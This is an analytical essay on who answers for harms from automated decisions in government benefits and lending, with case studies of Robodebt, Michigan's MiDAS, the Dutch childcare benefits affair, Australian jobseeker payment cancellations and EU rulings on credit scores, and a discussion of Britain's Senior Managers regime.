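The NTSB thought that an attentive driver would probably have had time to avoid the collision or make it less severe, so it is reasonable to give Vasquez some of the blame. Elish's concept applies better to how much blame she bore than to whether she deserved any. Only Vasquez faced a criminal charge, although several other people had created a job that people do badly, watching a machine that rarely needed help. They had also removed the second operator and the automatic emergency braking that might have made up for a lapse.

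### Assigning the blame in advance

Organisations often settle who will answer for a failure long before it happens. In Elish's example from aviation, American certification standards treat an autopilot as working correctly as long as it gives the pilot a specified time to take over. No certificate covers the handover itself, so if the pilot fails to recover the aircraft, the pilot is the only component that can count as having malfunctioned. A federal rule also makes the pilot in command directly responsible for the flight and the final authority over it, however much of the flying a computer does.

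A software contract can achieve something similar by describing a system as advisory. Suppose the company that supplies the invented debt agency's software promises only "recommendations" and requires the agency to confirm each notice. This clause is fair if the agency has enough staff to do so. But the agency has 20 reviewers for 20,000 notices a week. The supplier knows they can't confirm each one, yet under the contract every notice counts as the agency's own decision. In 2015, Tesla proposed a similar arrangement for drivers, in which the car would work out when to change lanes and the driver would approve the change by using the turn signal.

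A cap on liability then limits what the agency can recover. The six-month fault described earlier, with 26,000 wrong notices, would require 78,000 hours of repairs, which would cost $3.12 million at $40 an hour. If the supplier charges $400,000 a year and caps its liability at one year's fees, it would owe at most 13% of that. There are decent reasons for caps, since a supplier cannot see how each customer uses its product and a small company could not insure itself against unlimited claims. But the cap also gives the supplier less reason to look for faults, and people who receive wrong notices have no say in the cap.

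Approvals inside the agency can form a chain. A programmer certifies that the code matches the specification, an analyst that the specification matches the policy, and a lawyer that the policy is lawful. A director then certifies that the other three have signed. All four statements may be true even if nobody has checked whether employers report wages correctly. Knight Capital's chief executive signed a yearly certificate of this general kind.

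Many organisations also have a policy that names an accountable officer for each system. This can be useful because people know where to send complaints. Any further benefit depends on whether the officer can stop the system or get money to fix it. Green objects that oversight policies shift responsibility from leaders to front-line staff, and an agency does this when it names a clerk, who becomes a crumple zone, taking the blame for a system they can't control. Naming a director with a budget may instead keep responsibility with someone who can fix the problem.

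### Why a firm might pay for a signature

Organisations don't need bad intentions to prefer nominal review. Suppose that a lender decides 100,000 applications a year by computer and that 5% of the decisions are wrong. A proper check costs $25 and finds 80% of errors. The debt agency's checks paid for themselves only if an error cost it more than $750. For the lender, if a wrong decision costs it *L* dollars, the condition is

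0.05 × 0.8 × *L* > 25, or *L* > 625

Now suppose a wrong refusal costs the applicant $2,000 and the lender $100 in lost business. Each $25 check then prevents $84 of harm on average, so checking is well worth it for society. But the lender saves only $4 per check. Checking every application would cost the lender $2.5 million a year and save it $400,000, while applicants would gain $8 million.

Choosing which files to check reduces the difference but does not eliminate it. At these costs, the lender gains from checking a file only if it has more than a 31% chance of being wrong. If the applicant's loss is also counted, a check is worthwhile above 1.5%. Files between those two figures should be checked, but the lender has no financial reason to do so.

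A nominal reviewer may still save a lender money. Suppose one costs $1 per decision, or $100,000 a year, and catches no errors. Without any reviewer, the lender faces a 10% chance each year of a $4 million penalty, and a human signature on every file halves that chance. The signatures then save an expected $200,000 a year, twice what they cost. Proper checks would be worse for the lender even if they removed the risk of a penalty, because they would save $800,000 in total but cost $2.5 million.

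This calculation is weakest in assuming that a signature halves the risk. A signature protects the lender much less if a court examines the review behind it, as the Amsterdam court did with Uber's reviewers in Kraków. The lender might then dismiss the reviewers without paying for real checks, though its customers would at least know that a computer had decided.

Making the lender compensate applicants in full works only for errors that come to light. In the earlier appeals calculation, 11.2% of wrong notices were successfully challenged. If the same share of the lender's errors were, paying $2,000 for each proven error would add $224 to the expected cost of an error, for a total of $324. That is still far below the $625 at which checking pays for itself. To reach that point, compensation would have to be about $4,700 per proven error, more than twice the applicant's loss. Real lenders also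 care about their reputation, and some employ people who want to avoid harming applicants, so they may check more than they would on these invented figures alone.

### The Senior Managers regime

A penalty on a firm may have little effect on the person who sets its budget for checks. Britain's Senior Managers regime, which began with banks in 2016 after the financial crisis, is meant to affect that person directly. It makes named individuals responsible for regulated activities and requires them to take reasonable steps to prevent breaches, as Regulation Tomorrow's *FCA publishes Mills Review into AI and the future of retail financial services* (2026) explains. To hold a manager responsible when something goes wrong in their area, the regulator has to show that the manager failed to take such steps.

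Regulators have used the regime after a technology failure. TSB, a British bank, moved its customers to a new computer system in 2018 and locked many of them out of their accounts. In 2023 the Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA), which supervises banks, fined the bank's former chief information officer, Carlos Abarca, £81,620 for failing to take reasonable steps to manage the outsourcing of the work. Holding him responsible made sense because he had the power to test the supplier's assurances that it was ready, even though he could not have examined each customer's transaction.

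Parliament's Treasury Committee considered whether this carries over to AI when it questioned officials from the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) and others in October 2025 (Treasury Committee, 2025). The committee reported in January 2026 that the FCA and the Prudential Regulation Authority were not doing enough about the risks of AI, and it asked the FCA for practical guidance on accountability by the end of the year, according to a summary by the law firm Addleshaw Goddard. In April the Treasury, the FCA and the Bank of England rejected the charge that they were waiting to see what happened, and replied that existing rules already apply to AI (FIN, *Regulators reject AI “wait and see” criticism*, 2026).

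The reply is correct about formal responsibility, since a bank that adopts an AI system still has its named managers, but it does not establish what those managers can control. The FCA's own review, led by its executive director Sheldon Mills and published in July 2026, came closer to answering that question. Slaughter and May's *What the Mills Review says about AI in financial services* (2026) sets out the five levels of autonomy Mills described, in which a person may use AI as a tool, plan and act with it, decide on its recommendations, authorise actions it has prepared, or only monitor what it does within agreed limits.

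According to TLT's *FCA publishes landmark Mills Review into AI and retail financial services*, Mills found the regime robust at the first three levels but strained once AI prepares or takes the actions itself. The review, as quoted by Slaughter and May, still keeps firms and individuals accountable "even where aspects of model behaviour, performance and change sit outside their direct control". This policy adopts premise 4, and it is defensible because a manager who could escape responsibility by blaming the model would have an incentive to buy models that nobody understands.

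The boundary after the third level may be too generous. The recruiters and lenders in the European experiment made their own decisions using AI recommendations, but a biased model still changed their choices as a group. A senior manager could truthfully report that people make all her bank's lending decisions, yet she might know very little about what determines those decisions. The regime would hold her accountable only if reasonable steps included finding out. Mills recommended clearer guidance on the steps regulators expect, with monitoring and assurance tools to support those steps. Slaughter and May report that an FCA guide to good and poor practice should appear later in 2026.

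The UK government's *Reforming the Senior Managers Certification Regime Consultation Response* sets a target of cutting the regime's regulatory burden by 50% while keeping individual accountability robust. Cutting paperwork need not weaken control, since certificates that nobody reads don't protect customers. But if firms saved money by dropping their records of what a manager knew and did, regulators would find it harder to prove that the manager had failed to act.

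Naming an executive as responsible restores control only over what an executive can decide, such as whether to buy a system, how many people should check it and when to switch it off. Nobody gains control over an individual refusal. But someone with power over the budget now has a personal reason to care about errors that cost the firm only $100 each, if she believes a regulator may ask about them.

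### Whether technology creates new gaps

Some philosophers think talk of responsibility gaps is mistaken. In *There Is No Techno-Responsibility Gap* (2020), Daniel Tigard argues that people hold one another responsible by judging character, demanding reasons and imposing sanctions, and that where one of these does not fit, another often will. He thinks some of these practices can also extend to machines, which people can ask for explanations and correct when they go wrong.

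In *Artificial intelligence and responsibility gaps* (2022), Peter Königs doubts that autonomous systems create responsibility gaps and that any such gaps would be a problem. His doubt can be put as a dilemma. If deploying the system was an unreasonable risk, the people who deployed it are to blame for taking that risk, even if they could not predict the particular harm. If the risk was reasonable, the harm is an accident, and societies already live with accidents that are nobody's fault. Matthias partly concedes this when he says that society bears the cost if a remotely controlled vehicle falls into a hole on Mars through nobody's fault.

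Somebody had a duty to find out whether the system worked before using it on 20,000 people a week, and failing to do so is an ordinary kind of negligence. This is true even if the work was split among so many people that perhaps nobody knew enough to be reckless. The programmer relied on the manager's tests, the manager relied on the supplier, and no one measured the error rate. For a fixed matching rule, we can usually trace responsibility to someone.

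A better reply concedes the point about blame and argues that the applicant is still owed an answer. A landslide that destroys a house is nobody's fault, and nobody owes the owner a justification. But a city that refuses someone rent support owes her one even when the refusal is an honest accident, because it is exercising authority over her and claims to have a reason. She is entitled to hear that reason from someone who can defend it and withdraw it if it is bad. Asking the system, as Tigard may suggest, is not enough, because it can show that two income figures differed but can't defend treating a difference as grounds for refusal, and it faces no consequences for a poor answer.

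The sceptics are probably right, then, that gaps in blame are rare in administration and lending, and that those which exist resemble older ones. This does not weaken premise 4, which does not depend on a gap, and it makes the usual arrangement harder to excuse. If somebody was at fault for running a bad system, an organisation that tells the applicant that a call handler or the clerk who clicked is responsible has named the wrong person.

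## Automated administrative decisions

Benefit agencies provide the best-documented tests of the four premises because courts, ombudsmen and public inquiries have reconstructed several of their failures almost step by step. Three of these failures, in Australia, Michigan and the Netherlands, have become standard examples of the dangers of automation. The relevant questions for each are what the agency automated and how fast the system ran, which human step disappeared or lost its purpose, how the errors came to light, how long they took to undo, and who answered for them. A rival explanation is that the agency's rule, rather than its automation, caused the harm. If the rule was unlawful, slow and conscientious officials applying it by hand would have harmed people too, and the computer's speed would explain only the number of people harmed.

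### Robodebt

Unemployment benefit in Australia depends on what a recipient earns each fortnight, but the tax office's records at the time showed only annual earnings from each employer. The Department of Human Services had long compared these records with its own and found about 300,000 mismatches a year. Staff could investigate roughly 20,000 of them. They asked for payslips, from the employer if necessary, before deciding whether the person owed anything.

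Robodebt replaced most of this work with a calculation called income averaging. It divided a person's annual earnings by the number of fortnights and treated the result as what the person had earned in each one. Suppose that a fruit picker earns A$2,000 a fortnight for half the year and nothing for the other half. During the 13 fortnights without work she truthfully reports no earnings and receives A$550 a fortnight. Under a simplified version of the rules, she may earn A$150 a fortnight before her benefit is affected, and then loses 50 cents for each further dollar. Averaging gives

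26,000 / 26 = A$1,000 of supposed earnings a fortnight

0.5 × (1,000 − 150) = A$425 of supposed overpayment a fortnight

13 × 425 = A$5,525 of supposed debt

She owes nothing. The method is reliable only for people who earn about the same amount every fortnight. It can also miss real debts, and nobody complains about those errors. For example, someone who claimed all year, earned A$300 in every second fortnight and reported none of it would owe A$975, but the average of A$150 a fortnight would produce no debt.

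The programme began as a pilot in early 2015 and went through several versions until late 2019, according to Services Australia, the department's successor. Staff did much of the work by hand in the first version. The automated version of 2016 increased interventions from about 20,000 a year to about 20,000 a week. Each intervention started with a letter asking the recipient to check the tax office's figure online, so not all of them ended in a debt. But if the recipient did not reply, or could not find the payslips, the system usually used the average.

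The burden of proof had therefore moved from officers, who used to have to establish what someone had earned before raising a debt, to recipients, who now had to disprove an estimate. *Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme* notes that the debts went back as far as the 2010–11 financial year. So a casual worker might need payslips from an employer that had closed years before.

By early 2017, recipients, journalists and welfare groups were complaining loudly about the errors. That year a tribunal member, Terry Carney, ruled that an average alone could not prove a debt. The department did not appeal, so the ruling applied to only one person's case and set no precedent. The scheme continued until November 2019, when the government conceded in the Federal Court that a debt based on averaging was unlawful.

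The government undid the debts quickly once it had decided to. In 2020 it reduced to zero every debt based wholly or partly on averaging, and the prime minister, Scott Morrison, apologised (APRA's *Robodebt Royal Commission* (2024)). By then the scheme had wrongly recovered more than A$750 million from 381,000 people, according to InDaily's *‘Freight train of misery’* (2023). The Prime Minister of Australia's *Final report of the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme* gives a figure of more than 500,000 victims, which must include people who never paid. Compensation for the harm took much longer. The government agreed to pay A$112 million in a class action in 2020, and a further A$475 million in September 2025, nine years after the automated version began.

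A royal commission led by Catherine Holmes, a former chief justice of Queensland, reported in July 2023. In the preface, she called income averaging without other evidence "patently unreliable" (reprinted in Tasmanian Times, *Report*, 2023). She also described the scheme as "neither fair nor legal" (barnoldlaw, *RoboDebt Royal Commission Findings*, 2023). In a sealed chapter, she referred five officials and Morrison, who had been social services minister in 2015, to the new National Anti-Corruption Commission (Monash Lens, *NACC investigation into Robodebt reveals public service corruption*).

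The National Anti-Corruption Commission reported in March 2026 that two of the six had engaged in serious corrupt conduct (*Operation Myrtleford executive summary*). It found that in 2015 Mark Withnell intentionally misled officials in another department who were preparing the proposal for Cabinet, and that in 2017 Serena Wilson intentionally misled the Commonwealth Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about federal agencies. The commission cleared the other four. It blamed shortcomings in the departments for Morrison's failure to realise that he had received misleading advice (SBS's *Robodebt inquiry clears Scott Morrison but finds two others corrupt*). It did not refer either official to prosecutors, because their key admissions to the inquiry are inadmissible in a criminal trial and the remaining evidence was too weak.

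In Bovens's sense, this is a lot of accountability, because forums asked hard questions and published the answers. But for the recipients it was late and fairly indirect. The corruption findings concern lies to colleagues and to an investigator, which helped the scheme start and survive, rather than the decision to send out debts without evidence. Felicity de Somerville, who lost A$11,500 from her bank account without warning in 2017, called the lack of criminal charges "grossly disappointing" (Michael West Media's *‘Grossly disappointing’* (2026)). All the investigations that Holmes recommended have now ended, according to Canberra Daily's *Revealed*.

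### MiDAS

For almost two years from October 2013, Michigan's Unemployment Insurance Agency used a system called MiDAS to find people guilty of fraud without any employee looking at the case. MiDAS compared what claimants and employers had reported. One of its methods, similar to Robodebt's, spread an employer's quarterly wage figure evenly over the weeks of the quarter, so someone who worked for the first month and then lost the job would appear to have been working while claiming.

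When the records conflicted, MiDAS sent the claimant a multiple-choice questionnaire, often to an online account they had stopped using after finding work. One question asked whether they had intentionally given false information. Claimants had ten days to answer, and failing to answer could lead to an automatic finding of fraud.

Fraud requires intent, and a mismatch between two records can show that one of them is wrong but not why. An examiner would normally have had to ask the people involved to find out. If the state found fraud, it could demand repayment plus a penalty of four times the overpayment. An alleged overpayment of $1,000 could thus become $5,000 before interest, and the agency could collect the debt from wages and tax refunds.

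Claimants and a trade union sued in federal court in April 2015, and the agency stopped the automatic findings that August. It then reviewed 22,427 of them and found no fraud in about 93%. By the time it finished checking in 2017, it had found no fraud in about 85% of some 40,000 fully automated findings. The agency also checked about 22,600 findings in which an employee had played some part, and 44% of those wrongly accused people of fraud, which is still a serious failure. The gap between the two error rates suggests that people caught many errors the automated process would have let through. It does not measure exactly what a reviewer adds, because the two groups may have contained different kinds of case and the employees may have done very little.

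The question of who could be sued took much longer to settle. A group of claimants led by Grant Bauserman, a retired worker, brought a class action against the agency in 2015. The state argued that most of the claims were too late, and won in 2017 before losing in the Michigan Supreme Court in 2019. It also argued that it could not be sued for damages for violating the state constitution's guarantee of due process, but the same court rejected that argument four to three in 2022. The state then agreed to pay $20 million, and a judge approved the settlement in January 2024, more than eight years after the agency had stopped making the automated decisions.

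In a separate federal case, an appeals court in 2019 allowed a claim against individual officials to go ahead. Claimants also sued companies that had worked on the software. Those companies knew how the system worked but had no legal power to decide claims. That power belonged to the agency, which apparently did not know how often the findings were wrong. Romanchuk and Bondar's distinction between authority and capacity fits this arrangement well.

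### The Dutch childcare benefits affair

The Dutch tax administration paid parents a childcare benefit in advance and settled the amount later. From 2013, a statistical model gave applications a risk score, and officials checked those with the highest scores. Amnesty International found in its 2021 report *Xenophobic Machines* that the officials were not told why the model had picked a file. One of the model's inputs was whether the applicant had Dutch nationality. The Dutch data protection authority found this discriminatory and fined the tax administration €2.75 million.

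An official who gets a file marked as risky, with no reason given, does not know what to look for. She can ask the parent for every contract, invoice and bank statement, but one of so many documents is likely to be missing, and its absence then seems to confirm the risk score. Officials still reviewed the files in this case, but they lacked the information needed to dismiss a mistaken suspicion.

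The administration's reading of the law, rather than the score, determined what happened next. Parents who could not prove that they had paid their full share of the costs lost the whole benefit. Suppose a year of childcare costs €10,000, the benefit covers 90%, and a parent can prove she paid €500 of her €1,000 share. A proportionate rule would allow her 90% of €9,500, or €8,550, and she would repay €450. Under the all-or-nothing rule, she would have to repay €9,000. Officials also labelled many parents as having acted with intent or gross negligence, which barred them from ordinary repayment plans.

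Some of the worst decisions did not depend on the model. In 2014, a team of officials looking for fraudulent childcare agencies stopped the benefits of about 300 families because the families used the same agency in Eindhoven. The judges of the Council of State, the highest court for such disputes, had full files and plenty of time, but the court upheld the all-or-nothing rule until October 2019. It later acknowledged that it had held on to this strict reading for too long.

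The national ombudsman criticised the treatment of the Eindhoven families in August 2017 and recommended compensation. A parliamentary inquiry called the affair an unprecedented injustice in December 2020, and the cabinet resigned the next month. This was the largest political consequence of any of these cases, but Prime Minister Mark Rutte was leading a new cabinet a year later. Prosecutors declined to open a criminal investigation of the tax administration.

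The government promised every victim at least €30,000. Around 70,000 parents applied, and by 2025 the authorities had recognised about 42,000 of them as victims. Many were still waiting for a decision on further losses, such as a house or a business. As in the earlier arithmetic on reversals, assessing what a debt did to a family takes a person much longer than cancelling the debt, which takes one database entry.

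### Australia's cancelled jobseeker payments

In April 2022 Australia's parliament gave officials more discretion over cutting people's benefits, but a computer system continued to apply the old law for more than two years. Job seekers have to apply for jobs and attend appointments in return for their payments. Under the Targeted Compliance Framework, private employment firms record any failures, and people with enough of them enter a "Penalty Zone". A third failure there can cost someone four weeks' income. Before that penalty applies, an officer at Services Australia talks to the person and decides whether they had a reasonable excuse.

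Before the amendment, the officer had to cancel the payment if there was no excuse. Parliament changed "must" to "may", so the officer also had to consider whether cancellation was appropriate. It might not be if someone had missed a morning appointment but turned up in the afternoon. The Commonwealth Ombudsman's *Automation in the Targeted Compliance Framework* (2025) found that the agencies had changed neither the software nor the procedure. As soon as an officer recorded a failure, the system cancelled the payment. Nobody considered whether cancellation was appropriate, and 964 people unlawfully lost their income.

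Officers reviewed job seekers' alleged failures but not the cancellations that followed. Between April 2022 and July 2024, they investigated 18,170 alleged failures and overturned 27% after talking to the job seeker, according to the Commonwealth Ombudsman's *Fairness in the Targeted Compliance Framework* (2025), so they had the time and authority to accept excuses. The system made 985 unlawful cancellations in 27 months, little more than one a day, and a single officer could have considered them all.

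The error arose during preparation of the amendment because policy staff at the Department of Employment and Workplace Relations assumed that the department's lawyers knew how the automation worked, and the lawyers assumed that the policy staff understood what the new wording implied. Services Australia asked what removing "must" would mean and called it "critically important" to meet, but within about a month both agencies had concluded that the amendment merely supported existing practice. Later checks missed the error because they relied on the same conclusion. They compared the software with the department's business rules, and the Commonwealth Ombudsman could not establish that anybody had compared those rules with the Act.

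Outside lawyers noticed the problem in September 2023 while advising on something else. The department took almost six weeks to ask for formal advice, received a draft in March 2024, and paused the cancellations in July without announcing it. The Commonwealth Ombudsman thought the department should have acted once it had the draft, and wrote that it appeared to have passed the risk to job seekers. A letter from February 2025 still warned a job seeker that the next failure might lead to cancellation.

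The department began contacting the people affected in June 2025. By December it had paid 604 of them a total of A$872,964, or about A$1,445 each. It compensated only those whose payments it would not have cancelled if somebody had exercised the discretion properly. Anyone else had to send more information about circumstances that might be three years old, and people who had borrowed money or incurred penalties had to make a further claim. The Commonwealth Ombudsman judged this neither fair nor reasonable. As with Robodebt, recipients had to find the evidence to correct the agency's mistake.

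Formal responsibility was unusually clear, because Australian social security law treats a decision that a computer makes under these powers as a decision of the department's secretary. She was therefore responsible for 985 cancellations that neither she nor anyone else had considered. But she controlled the system as a whole, and eventually used that control to stop the cancellations. She also accepted the recommendations addressed to her department (DEWR's *Secretary's statement in response to Ombudsman’s report* (2025)).

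*Welfare advocates criticise federal government response to report* (The Point, 2026) says the government then announced A$44 million, largely to pay for people who would consider a job seeker's circumstances before any reduction or cancellation. Cancellations were due to resume on 26 October 2026. *Advocacy organisations alarmed by return of Centrelink payment cancellations* (Antipoverty Centre, 2026) reported that more than 80,000 payments had ended under the paused rules in one year. That figure is far higher than the 985 because the department had also paused other powers, including the power to cancel a payment when someone does not re-establish contact within four weeks. *Payment cancellations hitting local welfare recipients hard its claimed* (Wardley, 2026) describes a protest campaign against the framework's return.

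The same campaign group, the Antipoverty Centre, claims in *Today harsh Centrelink penalties return* (2026) that the agencies can again cancel payments without human oversight. This conflicts with the stated purpose of the funding, though the two may concern different powers. Reviewing 80,000 cancellations a year, at 45 minutes each, would take about 40 full-time reviewers. A national government can afford that, so if some cancellations still go out unreviewed, it will be because somebody chose not to have them reviewed.

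Appeals remain slow. O'Donovan (2026), in *An Australian’s Struggle for Support in a System Primed to Punish*, describes Mr R, who claimed a jobseeker payment in June 2025. Services Australia granted it on 21 July and cancelled it two days later because he had not agreed to a job plan in time. A tribunal decided his case on 16 July 2026, almost a year after the cancellation.

### How well officials do without computers

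Reducing delay is also one of the main arguments for automation. The US Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, reported in 2020 that 109,725 people died between 2008 and 2019 while waiting for a final decision on a disability appeal. Many of them were seriously ill and would have died anyway, but they spent their last months without an answer. A sound system that decided the clear cases in a day would have spared many applicants that wait and given judges more time for the other cases.

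Human decisions also vary a great deal. According to figures from 2011, the share of disability claims granted by each of the 15 busiest judges in one US Social Security Administration office ranged from under 10% to over 90%. Such offices normally assign cases in rotation, so differences between the claims are unlikely to explain much of this range, and an applicant's income depended heavily on which judge was assigned the case.

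The legal scholars Cary Coglianese and Alicia Lai argued in a 2022 article that critics tend to compare automated systems with an ideal official instead of with the officials agencies employ. On their view, opacity alone doesn't rule out using an automated system. An inspector who fines a restaurant for storing food too warm doesn't have to explain how a thermometer works if someone has shown that it is accurate. An agency could similarly defend an automated system by showing that it performs at least as well as the process it replaces.

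The Australian framework provides some support for this view, since meeting job seekers in person did not ensure sound decisions. The employment firms' staff dealt with job seekers face to face, but officers overturned 27% of the failures that staff reported in the Penalty Zone, often because a medical condition had prevented the person from complying or the person had confused one requirement with another. Between July and September 2024, Services Australia also concluded that 51% of the job seekers it assessed could not meet the requirements in the plans their firms had settled. The firms had already penalised these people repeatedly, so the figure does not apply to job seekers in general.

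Automation offers consistency, but this is worth having only if the rule is right. Income averaging consistently produced wrong results for casual workers. But an agency can reverse a consistent error in bulk, as Australia did with the averaged debts. Nobody could do the same for people who happened to be assigned a judge who refused nine claims in ten, because each refusal would need a fresh hearing.

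None of these failures refutes the comparative argument, because none of the agencies seems to have met that argument's condition. Michigan could have sent a few hundred of MiDAS's first findings to experienced examiners. With an error rate near 85%, even 50 would have shown that something was badly wrong. The Australian department could have compared averaged debts with debts its own officers had calculated from payslips. Such tests take weeks, and an agency can run them before anyone receives a letter. The tests would not have helped with the cancelled jobseeker payments unless the testers had also read the amended Act, because the software was doing what its specification required.

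### Speed or the rule

The delays between warning and action are also evidence that speed is not a complete explanation. The dates below are for the main unlawful or excessively harsh practice in each case, whether or not a computer carried it out.

| Case | Early specific warning | Practice stopped | Time between |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robodebt | Government lawyers' advice, late 2014 | November 2019 | About 5 years |
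| MiDAS | Federal lawsuit, April 2015 | August 2015 | 4 months |
| Dutch childcare benefits | Ombudsman's report, August 2017 | October 2019 | 26 months |
| Jobseeker cancellations | Outside lawyers, September 2023 | July 2024 | 10 months |

People can prevent a harm only if they notice the problem, judge it and act before the harm happens. In Michigan and in the jobseeker case, most of the delay came before anyone in authority recognised the problem. In the Netherlands, and especially in Robodebt, officials had good reason to recognise it and did not act. The department responsible for Robodebt had received legal advice before the scheme began, so the speed of the computers does not explain its failure to act.

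Speed contributed less to the Dutch affair than to the other cases. Slow officials and careful judges applied the all-or-nothing rule, and a proportionate rule would have reduced the invented €9,000 debt to €450 however the tax administration had chosen its files. The model probably had more effect on who suffered than on how much they suffered. It directed suspicion towards people without Dutch nationality, which supports a serious charge of discrimination but not one of haste.

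The jobseeker cancellations came from an outdated rule, and officials following the same instructions by hand would also have broken the law. Automation still made it worse. An officer who had to cancel each payment personally might have read the section and noticed the word "may", but the system cancelled the payment as soon as it recorded a failure, so nobody had a chance to hesitate.

MiDAS is the strongest evidence that removing people from the process itself caused harm. Employees applied much the same law to similar records and were wrong about half as often as the automated process. Even if the two groups of cases differed, the automated process treated an unanswered questionnaire as evidence of intent, while an examiner could have phoned the claimant and learned that they had never seen it.

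Robodebt is the hardest case to classify. Schneider's *Robodebt Royal Commission report unravels systemic injustice, requiring urgent reform* stresses the finding that people knew from the start that the scheme was inconsistent with social security law. An officer with a calculator could have produced the fruit picker's false debt, and staff did use averaging in the first version of the scheme. On that view, speed only multiplied the harm, by a factor of about 52 if we compare 20,000 cases a week with 20,000 a year.

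But the speed depended on the rule. To raise a debt lawfully, someone had to find out what a person had earned in each fortnight, which the tax data did not show. Getting the payslips was the slow part, which is why staff had managed only 20,000 cases a year. Averaging made 20,000 a week possible by skipping that step. The department could not have had both the new pace and the savings without some unlawful shortcut. To act lawfully, it would have had to hire many times more staff or accept the old pace.

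## Automated credit decisions

Lenders lose money when they lend to the wrong person, which gives them a reason to care about errors. The agencies behind Robodebt and MiDAS lacked this incentive. But lenders learn only of the mistakes that end in default. A lender that refuses somebody who would have repaid loses a little profit and never finds out, because that person has no loan to repay. A low default rate is therefore poor evidence that the refusals were right.

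### From application to notice

A nurse applies on her phone for a €5,000 loan to buy a car. She doesn't know that a telephone company has reported an unpaid bill as hers to a credit bureau, a firm that collects records of people's debts and payments. The bill belonged to someone else with the same name. Her application goes through six steps in a few seconds.

| Step | What happens | Where a person can intervene |
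|---|---|---|
| Application | She enters her income and the amount she wants | She can correct her own entries |
| Bureau data | The lender's system fetches her file, with the false bill in it | She could dispute the entry, if she had seen it |
| Score | A model estimates how likely she is to default | Its designers could, before launch |
| Cut-off | The system compares the estimate with a limit | Credit managers set the limit, and some lenders send borderline cases to an underwriter |
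| Price or refusal | The system sets an interest rate or refuses | She can turn down an offer |
| Notice | She receives the result, perhaps with reasons | She can ask for an explanation or a review, and staff may change the result |

In Germany, it is unsettled whether companies may send customers' data to credit bureaus in bulk without consent. A court in Lübeck referred the question to the EU's Court of Justice in September 2025, according to a paper in Bavaria's parliament (Bayerischer Landtag).

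The cut-off follows from what the lender stands to gain and lose. If a loan earns *m* when the borrower repays and costs *L* when she defaults, and *p* is the probability of default, lending pays on average only if

(1 − *p*) · *m* > *p* · *L*, or *p* < *m* / (*m* + *L*)

With a gain of €400 and a loss of €3,600, the cut-off is 10%. The model would put the nurse's risk at 6% on her true record, but the false bill raises it to 14%, so the system refuses her. At a risk of 14%, the lender breaks even if the loan earns about €586, so it might instead have offered her the money for about €186 more. She would then have had less reason to ask questions than after a refusal, because an expensive loan looks like an ordinary offer.

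MYbank, a Chinese online bank affiliated with Ant Group, calls its lending "3-1-0": three minutes to apply, one second to approve and no staff. *Jack Ma's $290 Billion Loan Machine Is Changing Chinese Banking* (Bloomberg, 2019) reported that the bank had lent about 2 trillion yuan to nearly 16 million small firms in four years, with about 1% of loans in default. That is roughly 11,000 new borrowers a day. If loan officers spent 45 minutes on each and did this for six hours a day, the bank would need nearly 1,400 of them on duty every day of the year, not counting those needed for refusals and repeat loans.

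In the United States, Upstart, a company whose software assesses borrowers for partner banks, told investors that about nine in ten of the loans made through it in late 2024 were fully automated. This figure leaves out applications that did not lead to a loan. The automated share of refusals is probably higher, because paying out money requires checks on identity and income that refusing someone does not.

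The nurse can apply elsewhere tomorrow, and a lender that corrects its mistake within a week may do her little harm. Her difficulty is finding someone who knows why the system refused her and can change the result.

### When a score counts as a decision

The firm that knows how a credit score was calculated is often not the one that decides whether to lend. In the case that led to the CJEU's *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), usually called SCHUFA, a lender refused a German woman a loan after receiving negative information from SCHUFA, a credit bureau. She asked SCHUFA to give her the data it held on her and to delete entries that she said were wrong. SCHUFA told her the score and outlined its method, but kept the factors and their weights secret. It said that it only supplied information and that its customers made the decisions.

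A lender in this position can reply that it made the decision but doesn't know how SCHUFA arrived at the score. Both statements may be true, and together they create an accountability sink that leaves the applicant without an explanation, even if neither firm intended it.

The Court of Justice closed part of the gap by treating a credit score as an automated decision when the lender "draws strongly" on it. The German court that referred the case had found that a bank refuses a loan "in almost all cases" when the score is too low. The Court of Justice reasoned that if only the bank's refusal counted as a decision, the credit bureau would have no duty to explain the score, and the bank generally would not have the information to do so.

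This puts the duty on the firm with the knowledge, but it makes whether a score legally counts as a decision depend on how another firm uses it. Verfassungsblog (2023) noted that it is less clear that a score can be a decision, and that the court relied on the referring court's description of how lenders behave. One bank may refuse nearly everyone below a certain score while another treats the same score as a minor factor. The applicant can't see how much weight the bank gives the score, and the bureau may not know either. vzbv, the federation of German consumer organisations, said in a position paper that there was still no general definition of when a score has this decisive influence.

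The woman had complained to the regulator in October 2018, more than five years before the judgment. After the judgment, the German court still had to decide whether national law authorised SCHUFA's scoring.

### What the bureau must explain

The CJEU's *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025) concerned a mobile phone contract costing €10 a month. The operator refused a customer because an automated assessment by Dun & Bradstreet found that she could not afford it. When she asked why, Dun & Bradstreet sent her information showing that she had very good credit, and said it had given certain social and demographic data "equal weighting". The Austrian court trying to enforce her rights saw clear indications that this did not match the profile behind the refusal.

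An expert told that court that she needed the mathematical formula, the value assigned to her on each factor and the ranges that led to the same value. He also wanted her to have a list of scores that the same rule had produced over a year, so that she could verify these. But the CJEU held that neither a complex formula nor a detailed description of every step is a sufficiently concise and intelligible explanation. The person must be able to understand which of her data the company used and how. It may be enough to tell her how far different data would have changed the result.

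For the nurse, a good explanation of this kind would be that the system would have approved her loan if not for the unpaid phone bill. She would then see that something was wrong. But several different changes would usually have reversed a refusal. The lender could tell her, just as truthfully, that she would have got the loan if she earned €600 more a month, and she would not learn about the bill. The court's requirement that people understand which data the company used therefore matters in practice.

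A regulator or court needs time to weigh a claimed trade secret against the person's interests. An Austrian court ruled against Dun & Bradstreet in October 2019, and the decision became final, but more than five years later the courts were still deciding what the company had to disclose.

### Germany's new rules and SCHUFA's new score

Germany responded to the SCHUFA ruling by adding section 37a to its data protection act, effective 20 November 2026. The Bundestag committee report that contains the text, *Beschlussempfehlung und Bericht des Ausschusses für Recht und Verbraucherschutz* (2026), presents the section as a conditional exception to the ban on solely automated decisions. Scores may not use a person's name, age, sex, address, social media data, payments into and out of bank accounts, or sensitive data such as health data. The old law allowed addresses as long as they were not the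 only data used. Bitkom (2026), a digital industry association, criticized the total ban on addresses in particular and said that a draft of the section failed to provide the legal certainty it was meant to create.

A firm that produces scores must disclose, on request, the data and criteria it used, the relative weight of those that mattered most, what the score means and who received it. It must keep this information for a year. People can also contest a decision based on a score, give their own view and have a human make the decision. These rights to challenge a decision apply separately to each firm's own decisions, so the scoring firm is responsible for the score and the lender for the loan.

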